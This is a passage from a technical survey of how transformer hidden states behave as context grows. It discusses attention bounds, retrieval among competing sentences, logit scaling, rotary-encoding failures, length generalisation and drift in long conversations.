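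*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ordinary transformer can't keep increasing one token's logit lead over the others as the text gets longer. A finite vocabulary supplies only finitely many input vectors, and every layer maps a bounded set of vectors to another bounded set, however long the text, so the logits are bounded too. If the highest and lowest logits differ by at most δ, every attention weight over n tokens lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. The theorem applies to heads that attend to the whole text, not to heads restricted to, say, the last hundred tokens.

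A single attention head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes. As the set size kept doubling beyond that, its attention spread more evenly across the items.

How soon this matters depends on the spread, δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread across heads was 5.7 in the open model Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.7 can put at most 7 per cent of its weight on one token. But the largest spread was 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B. If those spreads held at any length, the sharpest head could still put half its weight on one token among 2.6 million in Gemma 2B, and among more than 100 trillion in Gemma 7B. Some heads may therefore never come near the limit in practice.

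Spreading attention is also harmless when the task depends on frequencies. In the earlier dice example, a head that gives each six double weight puts two thirds of its attention on sixes at any context length, even though the weight on each roll shrinks as the context grows.

### The influence of one token

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, bounds the effect of a single token on the final hidden state. In a transformer with fixed weights, a fixed number of layers and bounded logits, replacing one token before the last changes that state by at most

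c / n

where c depends on the weights and the number of layers. The replaced token affects the last position in two ways. Its own hidden state changes by a fixed amount, but the last position gives it a weight of order 1/n at most. The hidden states at later positions also change, but each changes by order 1/n, so their average does too.

The bound can be too loose to be useful, even for fairly long texts. If logits range from −5 to 5, the proof limits a single attention weight in a text of n tokens to e^10/(n − 1), which exceeds 1 until n reaches about 22,000. Attention weights never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound gives no information about shorter texts.

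For the dice, Hahn's bound implies long-context stability. The step isn't immediate, because two texts from the same die can differ in almost every roll, and t changes of size c/t could add up to c. But the rolls are independent given the die, so their effects largely cancel. A standard result, the Efron–Stein inequality, limits the expected squared remainder to half the sum of the squared effects:

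E‖ε_t‖² ≤ ½ · t · (c/t)² = c² / (2t)

This holds whatever the network has learned and doesn't depend on Xu and Fang's elliptical inputs. It also holds with rotary encoding, because rotating a query or a key doesn't change its length and so doesn't loosen the bound on the logits. The remainder that Yan and colleagues measured over 128 rolls must therefore eventually go to zero if the network's weights stay fixed, but the bound doesn't show that this happens at any length people use.

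The same bound limits the model when one token determines the answer. Hahn's main example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer but moves the final hidden state by at most c/n. If the prediction changes smoothly with the hidden state, the flip's effect on the prediction shrinks toward zero as the string grows. Hahn proves that a transformer's loss on a next-symbol version of this task approaches the loss from ignoring parity. For strings of round and square brackets, where changing one early bracket changes which closing bracket may come next, the loss stays above the best possible by a fixed amount.

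Even a small difference can be enough for a correct answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, construct a transformer that recognises PARITY perfectly. This is compatible with Hahn's bound, because an output can stay on the correct side of zero while its size shrinks. They also use layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its own spread, to bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Hahn also notes that, for any maximum length, one can construct a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length.

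### Final states that almost coincide

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compare a text with the same text with its last token repeated. They prove that the two final hidden states become arbitrarily close as the text grows, if the vectors stay bounded and positional information fades to nothing with distance. Both texts must end in the same token because the hidden state depends on the current token, however long the text is.

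Rotary encoding doesn't automatically meet the condition on positions, because the logit for a given query and key oscillates with distance instead of settling. Even so, Barbero and colleagues found the predicted convergence in Gemma 7B, which uses rotary encoding. The prompt asked how many ones were in a string of ones. Once the strings reached about 50 digits, the final states for strings that differed by a single one were almost as close as the number format could represent. The distance between the states shrank more slowly when random digits came before the final ones.

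A run of identical tokens is an extreme case. If a text contained only ones, all the value vectors in the first layer would be equal, so their average would be the same whatever the attention weights and however long the text. The same would hold in every later layer. Breaking up the run should help, and in a copying prompt, adding a comma after every third digit did keep the states well apart.

Rounding can erase small differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 0.500 and 0.501 both round to 0.5. A hidden state that stored only the frequency of ones, in a single component, would therefore be the same for 500 ones as for 501 in a string of 1,000 digits.

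Barbero and colleagues also report mistakes by Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. They attribute the difference to early tokens having many routes to the final position, through all the positions in between, while late tokens have few. Gemini also often answered 100 when asked to count long runs of ones. These results show that such failures occurred in a 2024 model, but not how often they occur in current models.

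### Scaling the logits with length

One remedy is to multiply the logits by a factor that grows with the length of the text, so that a token with a fixed lead in logits keeps its weight. A token with a lead of 5 has a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens, and a factor of 1.9 would restore that weight among 10,000. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes one such method, Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies the logits by s · ln n, where n is the number of tokens, and learns a separate s for each head.

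*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ln n growth in a simplified model. If the scaling factor grows more slowly, all tokens collapse towards a single direction. If it grows faster, attention leaves each token unchanged, so the tokens stop exchanging information. But *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025), which assumes normally distributed logits, derives a factor that grows roughly as the square root of ln n.

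Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why these answers differ. The right factor depends on how many tokens compete closely with the best match. Let N(u) be the number of tokens, including the best match, whose logits lie within u of the highest. The critical factor is of the order of

the largest value of ln N(u) / u over all gaps u > 0

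Nine near-copies of the best match can require a larger factor than thousands of dissimilar tokens. Suppose all 9,999 other tokens in a text of 10,000 score 5 below the best match. The formula gives 9.2/5, or about 1.8. If nine of them score only 0.5 below it, the formula gives 2.3/0.5, or 4.6.

They also found no universal rule in their experiments. Beyond its training length, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text best with factors that grew roughly like (ln n)² or slightly faster. When a small GPT model learned its own factor for each length, the factors grew most like the square root of ln n.

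Scaling does help with retrieval. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a constant factor of 1.5 helped the model find one planted item in a long text at longer lengths, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position helped more. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero weight. If k tokens share the highest logit and the other logits are far enough below it, each of the k tokens keeps a weight of 1/k at any length.

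These changes also remove a cause of convergence. If the factor grows without limit, the logits can too, and the bounds of Hahn and of Veličković and colleagues no longer apply. Whether a hidden state must eventually stop depending on a particular earlier token is therefore partly a design choice.

### Length or competition?

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, November 2026) tests the lookup task directly on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Liu placed one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth in a text and asked the model for the code at the end. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of rival sentences in the same format. Some rivals gave codes for other keys, such as another noun, and some gave a different code for the river.

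Neutral text barely reduced accuracy, which stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The final hidden state still depended on one sentence among 32,000 tokens, even though the question and the last token were always of the same kind. This is strong evidence that hidden states in a working model need not become functions of the task and current token alone at these lengths.

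The result was very different with rival sentences. The table shows the median drop in the log-probability of the right code for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens.

| Surrounding text | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Neutral numbers, visible | 0.004 |
| The same numbers, hidden from attention | 1.20 |
| Rival sentences | 4.76 |

A loss of 4.76 nats makes the right code more than 100 times less likely. Liu concludes that competition, rather than length, damages retrieval.

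Part of this loss is unavoidable, though, because when two sentences give the river different codes, the text doesn't show which one Liu counts as correct. With m contradictory rivals, a reader gets the lowest average loss, ln(m + 1) nats, by giving each code a probability of 1/(m + 1). The next table compares this minimum with the losses on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| Contradictory rivals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
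|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| Smallest possible loss | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

About half of the measured loss comes from the ambiguity of the text. At 32,000 tokens, a text contained about 50 contradictory rivals on average, so about 3.9 of the 4.76 nats of loss were unavoidable. Sentences about other keys, which a careful reader could ignore, added little loss. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradictory rival, the average loss was only 0.02 to 0.34 nats, depending on the model. Every longer text with rival sentences contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether sentences about other keys become a problem at greater length.

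Liu also measured how much attention eight selected heads gave to the correct sentence. The logarithm of this quantity explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in the loss, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for the logarithm of the length. This fits the softmax formula, in which competing sentences that closely resemble the correct one get much more weight than dissimilar text. But even a good reader should divide its attention between sentences that contradict each other, and Liu didn't alter the attention weights to see whether the loss changed.

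Earlier researchers hid the filler from attention to isolate the effect of length. In Liu's test, hiding it reduced accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did no harm. The hidden text leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which the model doesn't normally encounter in training. Length may still reduce accuracy on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced the same model's accuracy from 59 to 36 per cent.

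### Different prompts, different states

Barbero and colleagues' nearly identical states are compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost never give exactly the same last hidden state. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume. The proof rules out the first case with a setting in which one attention head attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ, which gives them different final states.

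Random initial weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that gradient descent doesn't move them into such a set either, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of weights but can't flatten it to zero volume.

The theorem sets no minimum distance between hidden states, so it is compatible with long-context stability. Suppose a hidden state stores the probability that the die from the earlier example is loaded. After 100 rolls, texts with 50 and 51 sixes give probabilities that differ by about 10⁻¹³, but the usual 32-bit format rounds both to 1.

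With finite precision, the theorem's conclusion must fail for long enough texts. A hidden state with 128 components of 16 bits each has 2^2,048 possible values. Possible sequences of 800 dice rolls outnumber these values, so at least two sequences must share a hidden state, although those two might never occur in practice.

#### What the collision tests measure

Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs of states from 100,000 prompts, taken from encyclopaedia articles, web text and code. They found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and again they found no collisions.

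These tests would miss most of the convergence that matters here. In the larger test, the two prompts in each pair differed only in the last token, and long-context stability allows the hidden state to depend on that token. In the first test, the prompts were unrelated texts, so they usually differed in both subject and last token.

In GPT-2 Small, on prompts of up to about 500 tokens, the smallest distance between the hidden states of different prompts grew quickly at short lengths and then levelled off. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that collisions are unlikely at any length. That is reasonable for unrelated texts, but the result doesn't show what happens to two long texts with the same task and last token. A direct test would be to change one early token, keep everything else fixed and measure the distance between the two hidden states as the text grows. Under Hahn's bound, that distance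 should eventually fall at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the length of the text, unless the logits grow with length.

They also rounded the weights of three models to four or eight bits and found no collisions. This test doesn't address the rounding problem that Barbero and colleagues describe, which concerns the precision of the hidden states.

### The earlier states are still there

Even when the state at one position has converged, attention can still read the states before it. In Liu's task, the hidden states of the filler just before the question need not contain the code. The question produces a query that matches the sentence about the river, and attention then copies the code to the final position. A recurrent network without attention cannot do this, because it passes on only its latest state.

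Nikolaou and colleagues provide good evidence that the stored states together preserve the text. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidates for the next token until the resulting hidden state matches the stored one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error.

At each step, the algorithm already has the earlier tokens, so it only needs the hidden state to identify the current token. It would work even if the hidden states contained no information about earlier tokens. The theorem implies that the prompt can in principle be recovered from the last state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this to future work.

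Stored information can still be hard to use because a causal transformer never revises an earlier hidden state after reading later text. Zou and Tang (2026) tested this in *Trace as State*. They had models read a long text and reason about it, then gave them the text again with a record of that reasoning placed either before or after the text. Models scored higher with the record first in 26 of 27 comparisons across three models.

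The largest gains came on questions that required finding a node's parents in a long list of graph links. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview answered 29.2 per cent of these questions exactly right on the first reading, 43.0 per cent with the record after the text, and 81.8 per cent with the record before it. The text and the record were the same in both orders, but with the record first, the model could use it while computing the hidden states for the list.

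A simple memory problem shows why the order of information matters. Suppose a counter has eight possible values and a long list of instructions changes it. A reader who knows the starting value has to remember only the current value, which takes 3 bits. A reader who learns the starting value at the end may have to remember where each of the eight values would lead, which takes 24 bits. Zou and Tang prove that this gap can grow exponentially with the size of the state. A transformer has much more memory than these readers because it stores vectors for every token, so the problem is only an analogy for its difficulties.

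### Does long generation collapse into repetition?

Xu and Fang explain repetitive loops using their limit, in which the final hidden state depends only on the current token. If the rule for selecting the next token varies smoothly with this state, the selection also comes to depend only on the current token. Long generated text would then behave like a first-order Markov chain, however many layers the network has. A loop would occur where this chain has an attracting token that keeps leading back to itself, or a short attracting cycle of tokens.

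Copying an earlier passage word for word requires sharp retrieval, which the assumption of limited attention logits rules out. Copying over long distances can also violate the mixing assumption that distant tokens are nearly independent.

Text that has fallen into a loop also violates the theorem's assumptions. If one token repeats forever, the inputs have no variance, but the proof requires positive variance in every direction. If several tokens repeat in a cycle, each one determines tokens arbitrarily far ahead, so the text doesn't mix. The theorem therefore can't describe generation inside a loop, though it might describe how generation approaches one.

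Being first-order isn't enough to cause repetition either, since dice rolls form a first-order chain and never settle into a loop. Xu and Fang show what repetition would look like if the chain had an attracting token or cycle, but they don't prove that a trained language model's chain has one.

A first-order chain can't produce some loops. Suppose a model always picks the most probable next token and repeats "the cat and the dog and" endlessly. Here "the" leads first to "cat" and then to "dog", but a first-order chain would choose the same successor both times. Loops of whole sentences often contain "the" or a comma more than once, so an easy test would be to check recorded loops for tokens with two different successors. An induction circuit that matches the last few tokens, not just one, could sustain such a loop, and it would depend on the tokens that Xu and Fang's limit leaves out.

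Xu and Fang report no test on a language model. With Liu's neutral texts, the model's answer still depended on a sentence far from the current token, which is evidence against applying the limit at ordinary lengths. However, the model in that experiment was reading a supplied text, not generating a long one. A more direct test would have a model generate many texts of several thousand tokens from the same prompt, then select pairs that end on the same token before either text has begun to loop. If generation is becoming first-order, the two next-token distributions in each pair should grow more alike as the texts get longer.

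## What happens beyond the training length, or when the task changes midway?

Long-context stability describes what happens as a text grows without end, but training covers only texts up to some length. Yan and colleagues measured their ratios at positions the networks had reached in training, none beyond token 192. Beyond the training length, a hidden state can settle on the wrong function of the task and the current token, so more context brings it closer to a wrong answer. It can also fail to settle at all. A change of task partway through the text is a separate problem, because evidence about the old task then counts against the new one.

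### Settling on the wrong answer

In one simple case, we can calculate exactly how a short training length distorts the limit. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) studies a single attention layer without a softmax, trained on prompts with N examples of a regression task. Each example has an input x, a list of d normally distributed numbers, and an output y = w · x. The coefficients w are the latent task and differ between prompts.

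Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised form of gradient descent, started from suitable weights, finds the best weights such a layer can have. If the input numbers are independent with variance 1, the trained layer's prediction for a new input x after M examples is

N / (N + d + 1) · x · (1/M) Σ y_i x_i

The average on the right tends to w as M grows, so the prediction tends to

N / (N + d + 1) · (w · x)

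The correct answer is w · x. Yan and colleagues' regression network receives 63 examples before its last prediction. With that many training examples and six coefficients, the factor is 63/70, or 0.9, so the prediction ends up 10 per cent too small however long the test prompt is.

The factor is useful at the training length because an average over 63 examples is noisy, and shrinking a noisy estimate towards zero lowers its expected squared error. At longer lengths the average is less noisy, but the shrinkage remains because it is built into the weights. The table gives the expected squared error for six coefficients, as a share of the variance of the correct answers.

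| Examples in each training prompt | Factor | Error at the training length | Error in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 63 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 693 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

So the layer improves on longer prompts, but its error levels off above zero. The variation in its output across prompts with the same coefficients and new input also shrinks to zero, as long-context stability requires.

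A deeper network with positional information could learn a different factor for each prompt length. But training would determine those factors only up to the training length, and nothing would ensure that the network used the correct factors for longer prompts.

The limit can be much further from the correct answer if the inputs change. If every input in the test prompt is twice as large as in training, the average of y_i x_i tends to 4w, and the prediction of the layer trained on 63 examples converges to 3.6 times the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that larger transformers with a softmax handled such changes better, especially after training on varied input distributions.

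### Test loss that levels off

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, found similar plateaus in small trained transformers. In one of their tasks, a text contains the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the network has to compute

sin(ω · (number of 0s − number of 1s) / (number of 0s + number of 1s))

Izzo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on texts up to a fixed length and tested them on longer ones. The loss levelled off above zero as the test texts grew. The plateau was lower after training on longer texts and higher for larger values of ω, which make the answer more sensitive to the frequencies.

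The same pattern appeared in two-layer networks that had to predict the next token from the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last k tokens. When k is 1, this means counting transitions, which a network would also need to do for an unfamiliar Markov chain. The plateau rose with k and with the size of the alphabet.

Their theory explains why the error need not keep growing. Suppose two one-layer transformers give nearly the same output on every text up to length N. For any longer text, Izzo and colleagues construct a short text in which the relevant tokens appear in nearly the same proportions. Each transformer then gives similar outputs on the long and short texts, so the two transformers' outputs must also be close on the long text. If one of them computes the correct function, the other must be nearly correct at every length.

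The required training length N can be very large. One term in the bound grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, which gives a factor of 46,656 for a six-sided die, before other factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples this term. The proof is also for an idealised transformer that multiplies its attention logits by the logarithm of the text's length, so it doesn't show that training on 128 rolls is enough for Yan and colleagues' dice network.

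We also can't tell from a plateau in the loss whether different long prompts lead to the same hidden state. The loss of Zhang and colleagues' layer would plateau because every long prompt gives the same wrong function, but so would the loss of a network whose outputs stayed scattered by a constant amount. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could give the trained network many long texts with identical token frequencies and check whether its outputs agree.

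Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, had already identified a class of functions for which an idealised training procedure guarantees success on longer texts. For each n, the procedure considers transformers with a context window of n tokens that are exactly right on texts of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one that is nearly the simplest. If the function uses positions only in restricted ways, the chosen transformer is right on all texts of up to n tokens once n is large enough. Real training does not search for the simplest exact fit, and the theorem covers transformers with absolute positional encodings or none, not the rotary encoding that Yan and colleagues use.

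Fixed weights need not prevent a transformer from working beyond its training length. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) shows that one transformer with fixed weights can approximate suitable functions at every length. But the theory assumes that a longer sequence samples the same interval more finely, such as more frequent temperature readings over one afternoon. The paper's experiments support this assumption for physical time series, but text embeddings behave differently. A longer text usually adds new material rather than more detail about the old.

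### States that keep turning

The clearest measurements of a state that fails to settle come from networks other than transformers. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, trained networks to classify rows of a table after reading other labeled rows. The training tables had at most 1,000 rows, and the test tables had up to 128,000.

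These networks use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a running sum. After each row, the layer adds the product of a value vector and a key vector to a matrix:

S_i = S_{i−1} + v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ

where φ is a fixed transformation of the key. This matrix is a recurrent state that summarises all the rows so far. It is not a hidden state in the sense used for softmax transformers, which is the vector at one position.

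Schnurr and colleagues compared a causal network, in which each labelled row can use only the rows before it, with a non-causal one, in which every row can use all the labelled rows. They measured the angle between a table's state at each length and its state at 1,000 rows. The non-causal network's state approached a stable direction, while the causal network's state kept turning further away, most strongly in the deeper layers, as performance fell. Rescaling the state matrices to a fixed size during training didn't prevent the drop in performance, so growth in their size alone can't explain it.

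One possible cause is that the causal network processes early and late rows differently. When a layer processes row 10, its state is a sum over ten rows, but by row 10,000 it is a sum over 10,000. The next layer then adds up vectors computed from these very different sums. This explanation may not apply to ordinary transformers, because softmax attention divides by the total weight, which removes the growth of the sum. The causal softmax network also performed worse than its non-causal counterpart on long tables, but Schnurr and colleagues measured the turning only for linear attention.

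The angle measures how far one table's state turns between different lengths. States from many tables could still turn together and stay close to one another, which long-context stability allows. A direct test would draw many 50,000-row tables from one source and measure how widely their states are spread.

#### When each new row counts too much

The team also studied DeltaNet, a network that partly overwrites its state at each row instead of only adding to it. If the same key of length 1 appeared every time, the stored value s would change according to

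new s = (1 − β)s + βv

where v is the new value and β is the write rate. With β fixed at 0.01, the stored value is never less noisy than an average of about 199 rows, even after 128,000. To settle, it needs a write rate that keeps shrinking.

DeltaNet had learned to lower its write rates as it moved down the table, but not by enough past the training length. Schnurr and colleagues multiplied the write rate at row t by 256/(t + 256), which is 0.20 at row 1,000 and 0.002 at row 128,000. The network then kept improving beyond 1,000 rows and got only slightly worse at the longest lengths. This is good evidence that oversized updates caused much of the failure.

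They also kept a trained DeltaNet's weights fixed and used gradient descent to search for better states. With the states found for 128,000 rows, the DeltaNet outperformed the softmax network. The state matrices were therefore large enough to hold a good summary, but the network's own updates did not produce one.

### Rotary encoding at long range

In ordinary transformers, positional encoding can also change what a head computes beyond the training length. Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. For a fixed query and key at distance m, the attention logit is a sum of waves:

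Σ r_n cos(m ω_n + φ_n)

The two vectors determine r_n and φ_n, and the design of the encoding determines the speeds ω_n. In an example from *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026), the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

Longer texts can produce logits unlike those in training. Suppose a pair of intermediate speed starts at its peak and turns by 45 degrees over a training length of 8,000 tokens. During training, its contribution to the logit never falls below 71 per cent of the peak. At 32,000 tokens, the pair has turned by 180 degrees and its contribution has the opposite sign.

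Wu and colleagues study two resulting failures. In the first, which they call semantic reversal, a key that matches the query better than another at distance zero scores worse at other distances. In the second, the logit changes so little between neighbouring positions that the head can't tell them apart. Fast waves help to distinguish neighbours but make reversals more likely. They prove that, under certain conditions, for any pair of keys there is a context length beyond which a head can't keep both problems within set limits.

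In further tests on 49 long-context task settings, reversals were the main weakness on reasoning tasks, and poor separation of neighbours was the main weakness on retrieval. Rescaling the fast waves, without additional training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains show that the encoding contributes to some failures.

The analysis covers single-head logits and doesn't measure whether hidden states settle. For dice, Hahn's bound still guarantees that the scatter eventually vanishes, but rotary encoding can delay this and change which function the states settle on.

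### What padding does to a hidden state

Adding any text to a prompt moves the model's hidden states, so measuring the effect of a particular addition requires a control. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, using Gemma 2 2B to label online comments as toxic, threatening and so on. They adapted the model in three ways without changing its weights: an automatic search for better instructions, learned vectors added to the input, and learned keys and values added at every layer. The control was padding of matched length that was not adapted to the task.

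The table compares the hidden state after layer 18 at the end of each prompt with the state under the original instruction. The similarity is 1 if the two states point in the same direction after the average over all comments is subtracted. The scores come from the main performance test, which used several versions of each adaptation.

| Change to the prompt | Similarity to the original state | Score |
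|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.61 |
| Padding | 0.85 | lower than with no change |
| Better instructions | 0.70 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Learned input vectors | 0.47 | 0.73–0.80 |
| Learned keys and values | 0.16 | 0.74–0.81 |

How far the state moves isn't enough to tell whether a model has learned anything about the task. Padding moved the state, but the score fell. In the rest of the table, the score appears to rise the further the state moves, and the three useful changes moved it further than padding did, so distance is still somewhat informative here.

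More elaborate measurements also did little to distinguish useful adaptations from padding. After layer 6, a single average shift accounted for 96 to 98 per cent of the hidden states' squared movement under the useful adaptations and 95 per cent under padding. A linear decoder trained on the original states became less accurate under both. Such a decoder can fail because the states have shifted, even when they still contain the information it was trained to find.

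The average shift also had little effect when Aleksandrov and colleagues added it to the original states, recovering about 2 per cent of the improvement in score, no more than a random vector of the same length. When they instead transferred the difference between two adaptations separately for each comment, at a late layer, they closed 83 to 92 per cent of the gap between the two sets of next-token predictions. The effect in this task therefore depended on differences between comments, which averaging removed.

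For long contexts, the corresponding control would replace a run of solved examples with unrelated text of the same length. For personas, Yan and colleagues measure the share of squared distance that lies in the task plane. This is better than raw distance because it separates task-related movement from other movement. Measuring this share on prompts padded with unrelated text would show how much of its rise from 0.00 to 0.72 depends on persona statements.

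#### Drift caused by repeated padding

The kind of padding matters too. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied an agent whose model received a written identity at the start of each session. Tanner filled the context with text, asked the agent three test questions and measured how much the distributions of its answers differed. At about 143,000 and 259,000 tokens, the distributions had moved slightly closer together, which Tanner took as a sign that the identity was fading.

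However, the filler repeated the same bureaucratic text. When Tanner switched to varied text, the effect disappeared, at least up to 150,000 tokens, and Tanner now attributes the original result to the repetition. This fits the earlier finding that runs of identical tokens are an extreme case for attention, although Tanner recorded only the agent's answers, not its hidden states.

The null result is also weaker than it sounds. In short contexts, the distances between answers were already at their maximum, meaning the sampled answers to different questions had nothing in common. The distances were also at their maximum for the model without the written identity. The agent could therefore lose its identity completely without changing this measure, as long as its answers to the three questions remained distinct.

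### When someone swaps the die

So far, each text has had one task. Suppose instead that someone rolls the loaded die 50 times and then switches to the fair one without telling the reader. A reader who assumes a single die throughout has, by the switch, accumulated an average of 14.7 nats of evidence for the loaded die. Each roll of the fair die removes 0.243 nats on average, so the reader needs about 61 of them to return to even odds. By then, sixes make up 32 per cent of all the rolls, the frequency at which the evidence favours neither die.

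The delay grows with the length of the first stretch because a longer context makes the reader surer of the first task. After 500 rolls of the loaded die, this reader would need about 606 rolls of the fair one to notice the change.

Another reader allows for secret swaps, as in the earlier dealer example, but expects them with probability 0.01 after each roll. Say the loaded die alternates between a six and another face, and the fair die then repeats a cycle of five other faces followed by a six. This reader puts the odds that the die is still loaded below even nine rolls after the switch, while the reader who assumes one die takes 58 rolls. If the first stretch were 500 rolls long, they would take nine and 603 rolls.

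This flexibility makes predictions only slightly worse when the die never changes. On the alternating sequence, the belief in the loaded die moves between 0.94 and 0.97, and the predicted probability of a six stays between 0.48 and 0.49 instead of reaching 0.50. But as in the dealer example, the belief never settles. A network that represented it faithfully would therefore fail the test of long-context stability even on texts from a single die, simply because it allowed for a change.

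#### Averages and forgetting

A network that estimates the task by averaging responds differently again. Zhang and colleagues' layer gives every example equal weight. If a share a of the examples comes from old coefficients w_1 and the rest from new coefficients w_2, its prediction in a long prompt approaches

N / (N + d + 1) · x · (a w_1 + (1 − a) w_2)

After equal numbers of old and new examples, the layer predicts the midpoint of the two tasks, apart from the usual shrinkage. The new task makes up 90 per cent of the blend only when the prompt has nine times as many new examples as old ones. The order of the examples makes no difference, so the layer makes the same prediction whether the task changed recently or the two tasks were mixed throughout.

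DeltaNet with a fixed write rate would forget the old task instead. With the single repeated key and β at 0.01, half of the stored value comes from the new task after 69 rows, and 90 per cent after 229, however long the first task ran. DeltaNet would lose this ability with the decaying write rate that helps it settle.

Which of these behaviours a transformer learns should depend on its training. Each text in Yan and colleagues' experiments comes from one task, so a network gains nothing in training by preparing for a change. In their mixed persona prompts, the weight pretrained models put on a persona followed its share of the statements. This hints that the models average over the statements, but a test with a fixed proportion can't show whether recent statements count for more.

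An experimenter could test a midway task change directly on Yan and colleagues' dice network, with no new training, by joining 40 rolls of one die to 88 rolls of another and tracking the weights on the two task vectors. If both dice are equally easy to recognise, inference that assumes a single die would switch to the second die around the 80th roll. A much earlier switch would mean that the network discounts old rolls. A long stretch of intermediate weights, rather than a fairly quick change, would suggest averaging.

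### Drift over long conversations

In conversations, users change their minds, add instructions and contradict themselves, so there may be no fixed task for a hidden state to summarise. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, examined whether models move steadily away from the original goal as a conversation goes on. They compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. They did not measure hidden states.

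In one test, the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user increasingly asked for something else, such as personal anecdotes. Over eight turns, the average divergence from GPT-4.1 settled at about 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. In other tests, models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the divergence again stayed within a fairly narrow band. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift reaches an equilibrium instead of growing without limit.

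However, a roughly constant divergence could simply reflect that Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models, which would give different probabilities even in the first turn. It doesn't show that the models drifted and then stabilised.

The evidence that a force pulls models back towards the equilibrium is also doubtful. Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in divergence from one turn to the next on the current divergence and interpreted a negative slope as a restoring force. But if the divergence were 20 plus independent random noise at every turn, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one, and the regression would give a slope of about −1 without any restoring force.

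Their reminders are better evidence because they change the conversation. Restating the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, though the divergence sometimes rose again later. So the earlier statement of the goal was not having its full effect on the outputs. The result can't show whether the hidden states had lost the goal or still represented it without the model using it.

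Measuring hidden states would help. Dongre and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), who use changes in a model's internal activations to detect when it has lost its original task. Given the padding experiment, such a method needs a comparison with conversations of the same length that stay on the task. Otherwise it may detect added context rather than a lost task.

#### Length and failed attempts

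The content of a long context can affect behaviour even when the task stays the same. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four models searching for answers to difficult questions, often over dozens of steps. The models often gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer long before the context was full. Among searches of similar length, this was generally more common when a larger share of the steps had been unsuccessful. It was also generally more common in longer contexts when the share of unsuccessful steps was similar.

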